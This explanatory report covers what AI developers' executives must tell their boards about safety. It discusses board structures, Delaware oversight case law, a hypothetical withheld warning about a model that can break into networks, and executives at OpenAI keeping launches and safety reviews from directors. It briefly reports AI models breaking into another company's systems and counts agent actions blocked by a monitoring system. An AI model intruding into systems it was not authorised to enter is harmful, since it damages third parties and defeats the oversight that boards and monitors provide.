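# What AI company executives must tell their boards about safety, and what follows when they do not

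## How a board learns about safety, and the parts of a duty to tell it

A board of directors appoints, supervises and can dismiss a company's chief executive. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the board is the last body inside the company that can overrule the chief executive on safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, stop training it, or hold it back until better safeguards exist. Directors can act only on problems they know about, and they learn of nearly all of them from the executives they supervise. A reporting duty is an obligation to pass information to a board or one of its committees. Such duties can come from corporate law, contracts, a company's own policies, conditions that state attorneys general impose, statutes and industry codes.

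### From the test bench to the boardroom

Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive or chief scientist, who run the company under the board and owe it legal duties. In Delaware, those duties can make an officer personally liable for keeping warnings from the board. A technical lead is in charge of a model's development or testing and is usually the first to learn what the model can do. The lead may not be an officer, so a rule that binds only officers can fail to cover the only person who knows what the model can do.

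Suppose a tester finds that an unfinished model can break into well-defended networks. The tester tells the technical lead, who tells the head of research, who raises it with the other executives, one of whom approves a slide for the next board meeting. Each of them shortens the finding a little, and most have a launch date to meet. By the time it reaches a director, it may be just an amber box on page forty, even though nothing in the box is false.

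Boards typically meet a few times a year, and most directors have other work. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A director with so little time cannot go through raw evaluation logs and has to work from what the staff prepare.

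Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, started from this dependence and adapted to AI companies a scheme that banks use to divide responsibility for risk. Under it, research leads have the lowest level of responsibility and the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer the highest. Managers continuously discuss with the board what they expected, what they found and how much risk remains. Schuett advised against splitting the top job between two executives, because that dilutes responsibility. He also noted an old complaint that the staff who check on risk may not realize they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. This applies even more to directors, who are further from the work. His remedy was internal audit, a unit that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to management. He conceded that nobody had good evidence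 that the scheme as a whole works, so the argument for it rests on plausibility.

Some directors are also officers. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and sits on its board, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. "The board knew" can therefore mean that only two top executives knew. Effective oversight requires telling the directors who have no management job.

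### Which body has to know

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary corporate board, which shareholders elect. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has one. A safety finding at DeepMind has to pass through Alphabet's management to reach the directors, who also have search, advertising and cloud computing to oversee and may have little attention left for it.

The nonprofit at the top of OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's directors governed both in the service of a charitable mission. Since a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit has instead appointed the commercial company's directors. OpenAI therefore has two boards, and a duty to "tell the board" could refer to either one.

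Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public, states that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The balancing duty governs how directors use the information they have, but it does not by itself oblige a research lead to report safety information to them.

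Anthropic adds a body that the other companies lack. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects part of the board. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the seats as they stood in early October:

| Who elects | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
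| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacant |

While the fourth seat stayed empty, the trust had a majority of the seats but only half of the sitting directors. The chief executive, whom the board supervises, breaks ties and so would have decided any three-to-three vote.

After the share sale, the trust would still elect a majority of directors, but Anthropic would give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The firmness of the trust's position is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

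The trust's powers are also narrow. It can elect and remove directors, but, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It also doesn't manage daily operations. If trustees learn in March that the board failed to act on a warning in January, they can replace the directors, but the model may already have been on sale for weeks. A duty to tell the board doesn't help the trustees unless someone is also required to tell the trust.

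### Progress and incidents

Safety-relevant progress is a new capability, test result, research advance or loss of a safeguard that changes how dangerous a model could be, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is something that has already gone wrong.

The incident is the easier of the two to recognize. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after it found out. Nobody needs a theory of AI risk to see that directors should be told when their company's models break into another company's systems.

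One measure of progress is how much of a company's AI research its own model does. Anthropic estimated this for its model, Claude, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" refers to AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

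A board would want to know this figure even though nobody was hurt, nothing broke, and it is arguably good news for a company that sells Claude. Anthropic itself gave the reason: AI that helps build more capable AI could speed up progress and make the resulting systems harder for people to understand or control. When directors approved a set of safeguards in February, people led nearly all of the company's research. That was no longer true by August.

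A duty to report research statistics is much harder to write than a duty to report incidents. An incident has a victim who can complain, call the press or sue, but no outsider has any reason to ask for a statistic that executives keep to themselves.

If a rule required executives to tell the board once Claude led 10% of the research, it would also be unclear when that duty began. If the share rose in a straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August, it passed 10% after about two months. If it rose by the same proportion every month, it took more than four. Both paths fit the two published figures, and the date of the first is itself uncertain, because The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gave the share as 1% in March. Anthropic built the measurement from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%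 of its AI R&D work* noted two weaknesses that the company acknowledged, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to rate AI's own work. A lawyer defending an executive accused of reporting late could use these uncertainties to dispute when the threshold was crossed.

Even people with excellent access disagree about what the progress means. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. Yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that much of the evidence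 Anthropic had redacted from the public version "had multiple plausible interpretations". In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

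Assessments by people further outside the companies vary more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in-house that models do far worse on messy real work than benchmarks suggest. He used little or no Anthropic data because he thought the company had not released enough detail, so he and METR could both be right.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards or decisions are required. It helps less than one might hope, because it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of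 July 15, sixteen weeks earlier, was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further about a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted her as saying that, from her reading of the report, it looked as if the company had crossed it. If a duty to report depends on crossing such a threshold, an executive who says nothing may sincerely believe that it has not been crossed.

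### The five parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty needs a person who owes it, a person or body to whom they owe it, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence. Here is an invented clause that has all five:

> The head of model testing must tell the board's safety committee, within five days, of any test result that reaches a capability threshold.
> The board may dismiss a head of testing who knowingly fails to do so.

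A clause requiring "the company" to report to the board is weaker than one requiring "the head of model testing" to do so, because a company acts only through people. If the clause names no specific person, the tester may assume the research chief will send the report, while the research chief assumes the lawyers already have. When the report doesn't arrive, the board has nobody to dismiss for the failure.

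If the duty did not name "the board's safety committee" as the recipient, the head of testing could comply by telling a manager. Naming "the board" instead would help less than it seems to, because a chief executive who sits on the board is a director, and telling the chief executive privately would arguably be enough. Naming a committee with no executives on it closes that gap.

Most of the difficulty in drafting the duty lies in the trigger, which determines what must be reported. Without one, the head of testing must report either everything or nothing. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. No board can read 21,000 reports a month, so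 someone has to decide which ones it sees. A word like "significant" leaves that decision to the person the duty is supposed to bind. Naming a test and fixing a score in advance leaves that person less discretion, though the argument over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows that some remains.

Without the words "within five days", the head of testing could delay a report indefinitely without breaching the duty. They may have real reasons to wait, such as re-running the test, making one more comparison or not wanting to alarm the directors over a glitch, but the model could ship in the meantime. This part of the draft clause also has a gap, because it doesn't say whether the five days start when the result comes in or when the head of testing accepts it as real.

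For gradual progress, scheduled reports work better than reports triggered by an event. If executives must give the committee the latest figure on the first of every month, whatever it is, nobody has to decide whether something has happened that warrants a report. Many of these reports will be dull, though, and directors may have stopped reading them by the time an important one arrives.

Without the consequence in its second line, the clause would be only a request. Dismissal is one possible consequence, but it is weak when the board must prove what somebody knew. The clause could instead bar any release until the committee confirms that it has the test results. If executives then withheld the results, the company would miss its launch date, and nobody would have to prove bad faith.

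### Regulators and the public are separate audiences

Anthropic's published research figures and METR's report were both meant for the public, and neither would fulfill a duty to tell the board. A director can read a blog post, but the company decides when to publish it and what to leave out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and McCandlish defended the redactions for that reason and for commercial reasons.

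Those reasons may justify keeping evidence from competitors, but not from directors, who owe the company confidentiality. A duty to tell the board can therefore cover more than a duty to publish, including unreleased models, half-finished tests and a lead's private worry that a safeguard has stopped working. It can also apply while there is still a decision to make.

The weakness of a report to the board is that it stays inside the company. If directors read it and do nothing, no one outside learns that it existed. A regulator with the same report may be able to demand documents or impose a fine, but it has no vote on who runs the company. A company can also meet its duty to one and not the other. Its legal department can file a report with a state agency on time without any director seeing it, and executives can fully brief the board on a danger that the company never mentions to anyone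 else.

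## Delaware law on officers who keep warnings from the board

An officer who hides a dangerous test result from the board may breach a legal duty even if no contract or company policy mentions test results. At most of the large American developers, that duty comes from Delaware law. US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about what directors and officers owe a company, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI nonprofit are all Delaware corporations. Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada, so Delaware's rulings would not bind a court judging its executives.

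Delaware's Court of Chancery hears these disputes without a jury and often rules before either side has proved anything. At that stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach. The defendants in the main cases below then settled or won dismissal on other grounds, so most of what follows about their conduct was alleged but never proved.

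### The oversight duty

The oversight duty is the duty to keep a working system for reporting serious risks and to act on what it shows. Lawyers also call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark International. The company had pleaded guilty to a felony in an investigation of payments to doctors for referring patients. The investigation and its aftermath cost the company about $250 million, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice the wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a system exists to bring them timely information. He also thought a claim that directors had breached this duty might be the hardest in corporate law for a stockholder to win.

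The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The stockholders who sued the directors lost, because the bank had a reporting system and the directors had no sign that it was failing.

Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags* describes two kinds of claim that a stockholder can bring after *Stone*. An information-systems claim must allege that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system. A red-flags claim must allege that the system produced signs of serious wrongdoing or risk and that the directors knowingly failed to respond.

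Both claims require bad faith. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explained that stockholders have to show that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags brought to their attention. A director who approves a mediocre reporting system, skims the reports and misjudges them has been careless but has not acted in bad faith. Most claims fail to meet this requirement because the stockholder has to describe what directors knew and intended before the court will order the company to hand over its internal messages.

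### Reports that never reached the directors

In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Blue Bell, a privately held company, recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, inspected the company's records and sued. His main evidence, according to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, was that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, and none were mentioned in the board's minutes for that year.

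The directors answered that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, hired outside auditors and complied with food regulations, and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Court of Chancery agreed that Marchand was challenging how well the monitoring worked, not whether it existed, and dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in 2019. Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, reports that the judges found no food-safety committee, no procedure for regular safety reports to directors, and no discussion of the positive tests in the minutes. All of Blue Bell's safety work took place below board level. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concluded from the ruling that a board that leaves compliance entirely to managers may have failed in its own duty.

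The court also let Marchand sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and a vice president for ignoring the contamination. That claim depended on whether the directors could judge Kruse impartially. One director owed his rise in the company to the Kruse family, and a local fundraising campaign had led to a building being named after him. The court doubted that director's independence, and his vote decided whether the claim could go ahead.

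*In re Boeing* (2021) concerned two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, directors did not discuss it regularly, and managers reported on it when they saw fit. The directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, mainly as a problem of publicity and litigation, and the plane kept flying until the second crash five months later. The court allowed an information-systems claim for the period before the first crash and a red-flags claim for the period after it. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

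A safety committee that exists only on paper would not protect a company's leaders. *Hughes v. Hu* (2020) was about Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts whose audit committee had received warnings about its accounts for years. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post that applies the oversight duty to AI, notes that the court refused to accept the "trappings of oversight" as a defense.

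### McDonald's and the officers' own duty

Until January 2023, Delaware law was unsettled on whether officers who are not directors owe a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery then ruled that they do, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*.

While David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's, workers filed a coordinated set of harassment complaints with a federal agency and then walked out in 30 cities. Workers later filed a second set of complaints and went on strike in ten cities. Stockholders alleged that Fairhurst ignored the problem, told no director about it and harassed employees himself. He argued that only directors owe an oversight duty.

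Laster began his answer by pointing out that part-time directors rely on full-time officers for information. He added that the Delaware Supreme Court had already held that officers owe the same duties as directors. Officers are also agents of the company, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the company would want to have, including some that the agent should have known but didn't. If an officer told the board that gathering and reporting information wasn't part of the job, Laster thought, the directors would quickly correct or replace that officer.

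He defined a red flag as information that is material to the officer's duties or that a senior officer or the board would want. That could cover a dangerous test result even if nobody had done anything wrong. An officer generally has to report only on their own area, so a sales chief need not audit model tests. But an officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law must report it even if it concerns another area, and any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent warning.

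Officers, like directors, are liable for an oversight failure only if they acted in bad faith. Fairhurst's alleged harassment made bad faith easy to infer. An AI executive who withholds a test result from the board would probably have a more defensible explanation, such as doubts about the test method.

Laster discussed two older cases that are closer to that of an executive who keeps silent about danger. In a 2009 case about the insurer AIG, a judge inferred that two senior executives knew of fraud and concealed it when they should have told the independent directors. Both men were also directors, so the ruling did not settle what duties officers owe. In *Tower Air* (2005), an airline's safety director had told officers about maintenance problems and, according to the complaint, they did nothing. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because "Lives are on the line." In a footnote,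 though, it was "less sure" about the officers' alleged failure to tell the directors than about their alleged failure to fix the planes.

The ruling also left it unclear which employees count as officers. Mintz's *Delaware Court of Chancery Extends the Fiduciary Duty of Oversight* (2023) considered it reasonable to infer that the duty covers all corporate officers. It pointed to Delaware's statutory definition, under which a company's bylaws or a board resolution set officers' titles and duties. A chief scientist may therefore be an officer at one developer and an ordinary employee at another. Delaware law also treats chief executives and the heads of finance and legal affairs as agreeing, by taking the job, that stockholders can sue them in Delaware. A chief scientist is treated this way only if the company's securities filings name them among its highest-paid executives or they agree in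 writing. Delaware courts might therefore have no power over the chief scientist of a private company in California.

### Deceiving the board, and the duty Delaware did not write down

A separate rule covers executives who mislead their own boards. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), John Haley, chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with Willis. During the negotiations, he discussed with an investor in Willis a pay plan that could have multiplied his earnings at the merged company, and he did not tell his board. The Court of Chancery thought it was enough that the directors knew he would run a larger business and would probably earn more.

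The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and revived the stockholders' suit. It held that a fact is material if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors making a careful decision. Under this approach, one withheld fact can be enough, and a stockholder does not have to show that the board lacked a reporting system or that anyone ignored a series of warnings.

Haley had a personal stake in the deal, though, and a safety finding is not a conflict of interest. A stockholder would have to argue that an executive who withholds a safety finding before a profitable launch has a comparable stake, perhaps because a large share award depends on the launch. That argument would be stronger if directors were voting on the release than if they were receiving a routine update.

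Other states can use a plainer rule from the Model Business Corporation Act, a template drafted by a committee of the American Bar Association that many states have adopted in whole or in part. Section 8.42(b) requires officers to share information with their superior, or the board or committee they report to, if it falls within the scope of their job and they know it is material to the recipient. They must also report actual or probable material violations of law and material breaches of duty by the company's staff.

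Delaware has not adopted the Model Business Corporation Act. Its judges impose much the same duty to inform through agency law, which leaves more room to dispute the details. Even section 8.42(b) of the act would not always require a warning to reach the directors, because a chief scientist who reports to the chief executive satisfies the first part by telling the chief executive.

### A warning on day 0

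Suppose a Delaware company's testers find on day 0 that a new model can break into well-defended networks, an ability that the company's published safety policy treats as a capability threshold. The head of testing tells the chief scientist, who tells the chief executive the same day. The chief executive tells nobody. The company releases the model on day 30. This breaks a state law that requires the company to follow its own policy. On day 60, criminals use the model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the company has to pay for the damage. The directors learn of the test on day 90.

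| Person | What a stockholder must plead | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | They made no good-faith effort to set up a system for hearing about dangerous capabilities | A safety committee existed and nobody told it |
| Chief executive | They knew how serious the result was and deliberately neither acted on it nor told the board | They doubted the test or trusted the safeguards |
| Chief scientist | They were an officer and knowingly stayed silent after seeing the model go on sale | They reported the result upward on day 0 |
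| Head of testing | They failed to make a reasonable effort to pass the result on | They told the chief scientist on day 0 |

The stockholder's best case is against the chief executive, but silence alone may not be enough. Under *McDonald's*, the failure to act must be sustained, systematic or striking enough to suggest bad faith. Thirty days of silence followed by a release might qualify. A chief executive who had ordered a second test and was waiting for the result on day 30 would have a decent defense, and one who honestly forgot would have a better one. If the chief executive had told the directors on day 29 that the model had passed every test, that lie would be far stronger evidence of bad faith than silence.

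It is hard to say whether officers are liable for carelessness. Laster cited a 2010 decision, *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner*, under which officers must pass material information to a superior or the board and are liable if they fail to do so through disloyalty or gross negligence. Gross negligence in Delaware means something close to recklessness, but it does not require a conscious decision to do wrong. A stockholder could therefore argue that a chief executive who recklessly failed to pass on the result broke an agent's duty to inform. The defense would reply that this is really an oversight claim, which requires bad faith.

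Laster wrote of reporting upward "to more senior officers or to the board", and the chief scientist's report to the chief executive on day 0 fits those words. By day 30, however, the chief scientist has seen the model go on sale with the danger in it. The chief executive's inaction is arguably now a red flag too, and reporting it to the chief executive would be pointless. The AIG ruling suggests that the chief scientist should then tell the independent directors. No case cited here required a subordinate to go over the chief executive's head about a product that might be dangerous, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell the chief scientist to do it anyway.

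Until day 90, the directors can say that they relied in good faith on their officers, which Delaware's statute allows. From then on, they know of a red flag themselves, and a stockholder could bring a red-flags claim against them if they knowingly leave the model on sale.

Suppose that the criminals never find the model. The chief executive's conduct is just as bad, but the company has lost nothing, so a stockholder has no damages to recover and little reason to sue. The board can still dismiss the chief executive, but Delaware law does least after a near miss, when a report could still prevent the harm.

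If the hospitals are harmed but the company broke no law, the stockholder has to persuade a court that the oversight duty covers dangers that arise from legal conduct.

### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

Goodwin noted that the court in *Marchand* called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell. An ice-cream maker can lose its business if its products poison customers. Some scholars argue that the safety of AI models is also mission critical, so directors must have a system for hearing about it regardless of what regulations require.

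Stanford Law School's post argues that safety and controllability could plausibly count as "mission critical" at companies that let AI systems modify their own code or training with little human review, though it acknowledges that no court has yet agreed. The post says that selling many products would not weaken the case, because a failure in a shared system would spread through all of them. By that reasoning, the argument would also cover Alphabet.

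The main objection is that Delaware courts police illegal conduct and leave business risk to directors. Companies exist to take risks, and judges who know how a risk turned out are badly placed to say whether it was reasonable to take. In the SolarWinds case, attackers had corrupted a software company's updates and used them to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Stockholders accused the directors of failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in 2022 because the complaint lacked facts showing bad faith, and the Supreme Court affirmed. As in the hospital attack, outsiders caused the damage through a company's software, so a developer's lawyers would rely heavily on the case.

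The objection is strong but incomplete. In *Caremark*, Allen described a reporting system that covered both legal compliance and business performance, so the duty to have one was never only about crime. *Marchand* also shows that a company can comply with its regulations while its board fails to monitor safety. But Blue Bell and Boeing worked in industries with extensive safety rules, and an AI developer may be able to release a dangerous model without breaking any.

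New statutes may narrow this gap, because a law that requires a developer to follow its own safety policy makes some departures from that policy illegal. The Stanford post advises a company's top lawyer to present AI safety to the board as a compliance and safety matter rather than a business risk. A stockholder would then have the strongest case if directors heard that a particular design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead without requiring controls. A lawyer who follows this advice helps the directors understand the danger but also creates evidence against them if they ignore it, so some lawyers will prefer to write a vaguer memo.

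Anthropic looks like the best candidate for the label, since AI is its whole business and its stated public purpose is to develop AI responsibly. But the label helps mainly with an information-systems claim, which alleges that the board had no system at all. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so a stockholder would have to show that the committee was a sham. If the committee functioned and an executive hid one result from it, the directors could use that concealment as their defense.

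In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee.

### Who can sue, and for what

A claim that an officer harmed the company belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to bring it. A stockholder can take over the claim in a derivative suit, in which any money recovered goes to the company. Before suing, the stockholder must ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Under a 2021 ruling about Facebook's board, asking is futile if at least half of the directors benefited personally from the misconduct, face a substantial likelihood of liability over it, or lack independence from someone who benefited or faces such liability.

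Directors' independence can decide a case. In early October, Anthropic's board had six sitting directors, including the chief executive and a sibling. With such a board, a stockholder suing the chief executive would probably need to disqualify only one more director. Filling the vacant seventh seat with an independent director would raise that number to two.

The McDonald's stockholders failed at this step. They argued that nine directors faced liability themselves and so could not fairly decide whether to sue Fairhurst. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against those directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023), issued the same day, dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, because directors who faced no liability could fairly decide whether to sue him. The case that established officers' oversight duty ended without a finding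 that Fairhurst had breached it.

The more thoroughly an officer conceals warnings from directors, the less likely the directors are to face liability, and the more firmly they control any claim against the officer. They may well be angry enough to sue, but suing a chief executive means publishing embarrassing documents and might unsettle investors, so they can decide that a quiet departure is less harmful. If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee takes over its claims and has fewer reasons not to sue.

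Boards do sometimes sue. McDonald's paid its chief executive to leave, then found unusually strong evidence that he had lied to its internal investigation. The law firm Goodwin (2023) recounts that the company sued him and that he agreed to return $105 million.

Since August 2022, Delaware companies have been able to add exculpation clauses to their charters that protect senior officers from paying damages for carelessness when stockholders sue on their own behalf. These clauses cannot cover bad faith. For officers, unlike directors, they also cannot cover claims that belong to the company, which include most oversight claims. Officers therefore have less legal protection than directors, though most strong cases settle and insurers often pay, as they did at Boeing.

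Evidence has become harder to get. Marchand built his case on minutes he obtained by inspecting company records, and Boeing gave its stockholders hundreds of thousands of pages. Even then, companies could resist. *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, which defended the McDonald's board, reports that the company won a 2021 trial over a demand for its records.

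In March 2025 Delaware further narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. A stockholder with a proper purpose can now generally inspect only a fixed list of formal documents, such as board minutes and materials that directors received. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. To get other records, such as e-mails, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

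Stockholders can still use Marchand's method after this change, because they can readily get board minutes, and minutes that never mention safety are evidence that the directors heard nothing about it. But in the day-0 example, the best evidence against the chief executive is the chief scientist's message, which shows who kept the warning from the board. No director ever received that message, so it falls outside the list and a stockholder will struggle to get it.

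### What a stock-exchange listing adds

Anthropic's planned share sale would bring it under federal securities law as well. A listed company must maintain disclosure controls, procedures for collecting the information it has to publish and getting it to senior managers in time to decide what to disclose. The chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have evaluated these controls.

In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, used this rule against First American, an insurer of property titles. The executives who approved the company's public statement about a flaw that exposed customers' documents did not know that its security staff had known about the flaw for months. First American paid a penalty of about $488,000. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone had acted in bad faith or that stockholders had lost money.

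A similar case could arise at a listed AI developer if its testers knew about a dangerous capability while its executives told investors the model was safe. But the rule is a poor fit for the day-0 example, because it is designed to get information to senior managers, and in that example the chief executive already knows. Executives must tell the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and about fraud by managers, but securities law has no equivalent requirement for dangerous models. Disclosure controls also cover only what a company must disclose to investors, so they may not cover a capability that endangers strangers without threatening the share price.

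Directors have a personal reason to ask questions when their company sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue them over material misstatements or omissions in the registration statement. A director's main defense is to have made a reasonable investigation, and asking for the raw test results before the sale would be part of that investigation.

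## OpenAI, 2022–2023: launches and safety reviews the board was not told about

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer believed what he told them. Five days later he returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

At the time, one nonprofit board governed all of OpenAI. In late 2022 it had nine members, including Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Three outside directors later turned against Altman: Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

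Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, took to trial in spring 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, either in court or in depositions, which are interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. Most were describing conversations from years earlier, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

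OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner claimed in a 2024 podcast that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She later repeated this under oath in a video deposition, which jurors watched on May 6, 2026. According to The Verge's live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*), she said that not being told hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

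Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. It was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. These ties gave jurors good reason to discount her testimony, but it matches Toner's on this point.

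Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's removal, defended the launch in *The Economist*, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On this view, the launch made an old model easier for the public to use but added no new capability that should have concerned directors.

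That is a good argument against the idea that Altman hid a dangerous breakthrough. Management had already shown the directors a stronger model, GPT-4, in the summer of 2022, according to an extract from Toner's deposition in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. But Taylor and Summers were arguing about the importance of what the directors missed, which does not refute Toner's claim that they missed it. A launch can also change the risk from an old model by giving millions of people access to it.

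The ChatGPT launch shows a difficulty in drafting a reporting duty. A rule requiring executives to tell the board about every new model would not have covered ChatGPT, because the underlying model was not new. A rule covering every public launch would have included it, but would also have required executives to notify directors about every minor product.

### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

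The Deployment Safety Board was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft group that reviewed models before release. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had a contractual right to use its models, so either company could release a model to the public. Despite its name, the group was not a board of directors and could not fire Altman.

The group's approval was not strong evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Still, its review gave people a chance to object before users got the model.

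In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the group had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. These details come from the press, but McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's claim about the three enhancements was a factor in his dismissal. Her short answer to a lawyer's question doesn't establish how many enhancements the group had approved or whether Altman knew the correct number.

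Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, described the test at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that Altman's failure to disclose the test was another factor in his dismissal. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the outside directors found out when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway as the director left a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test.

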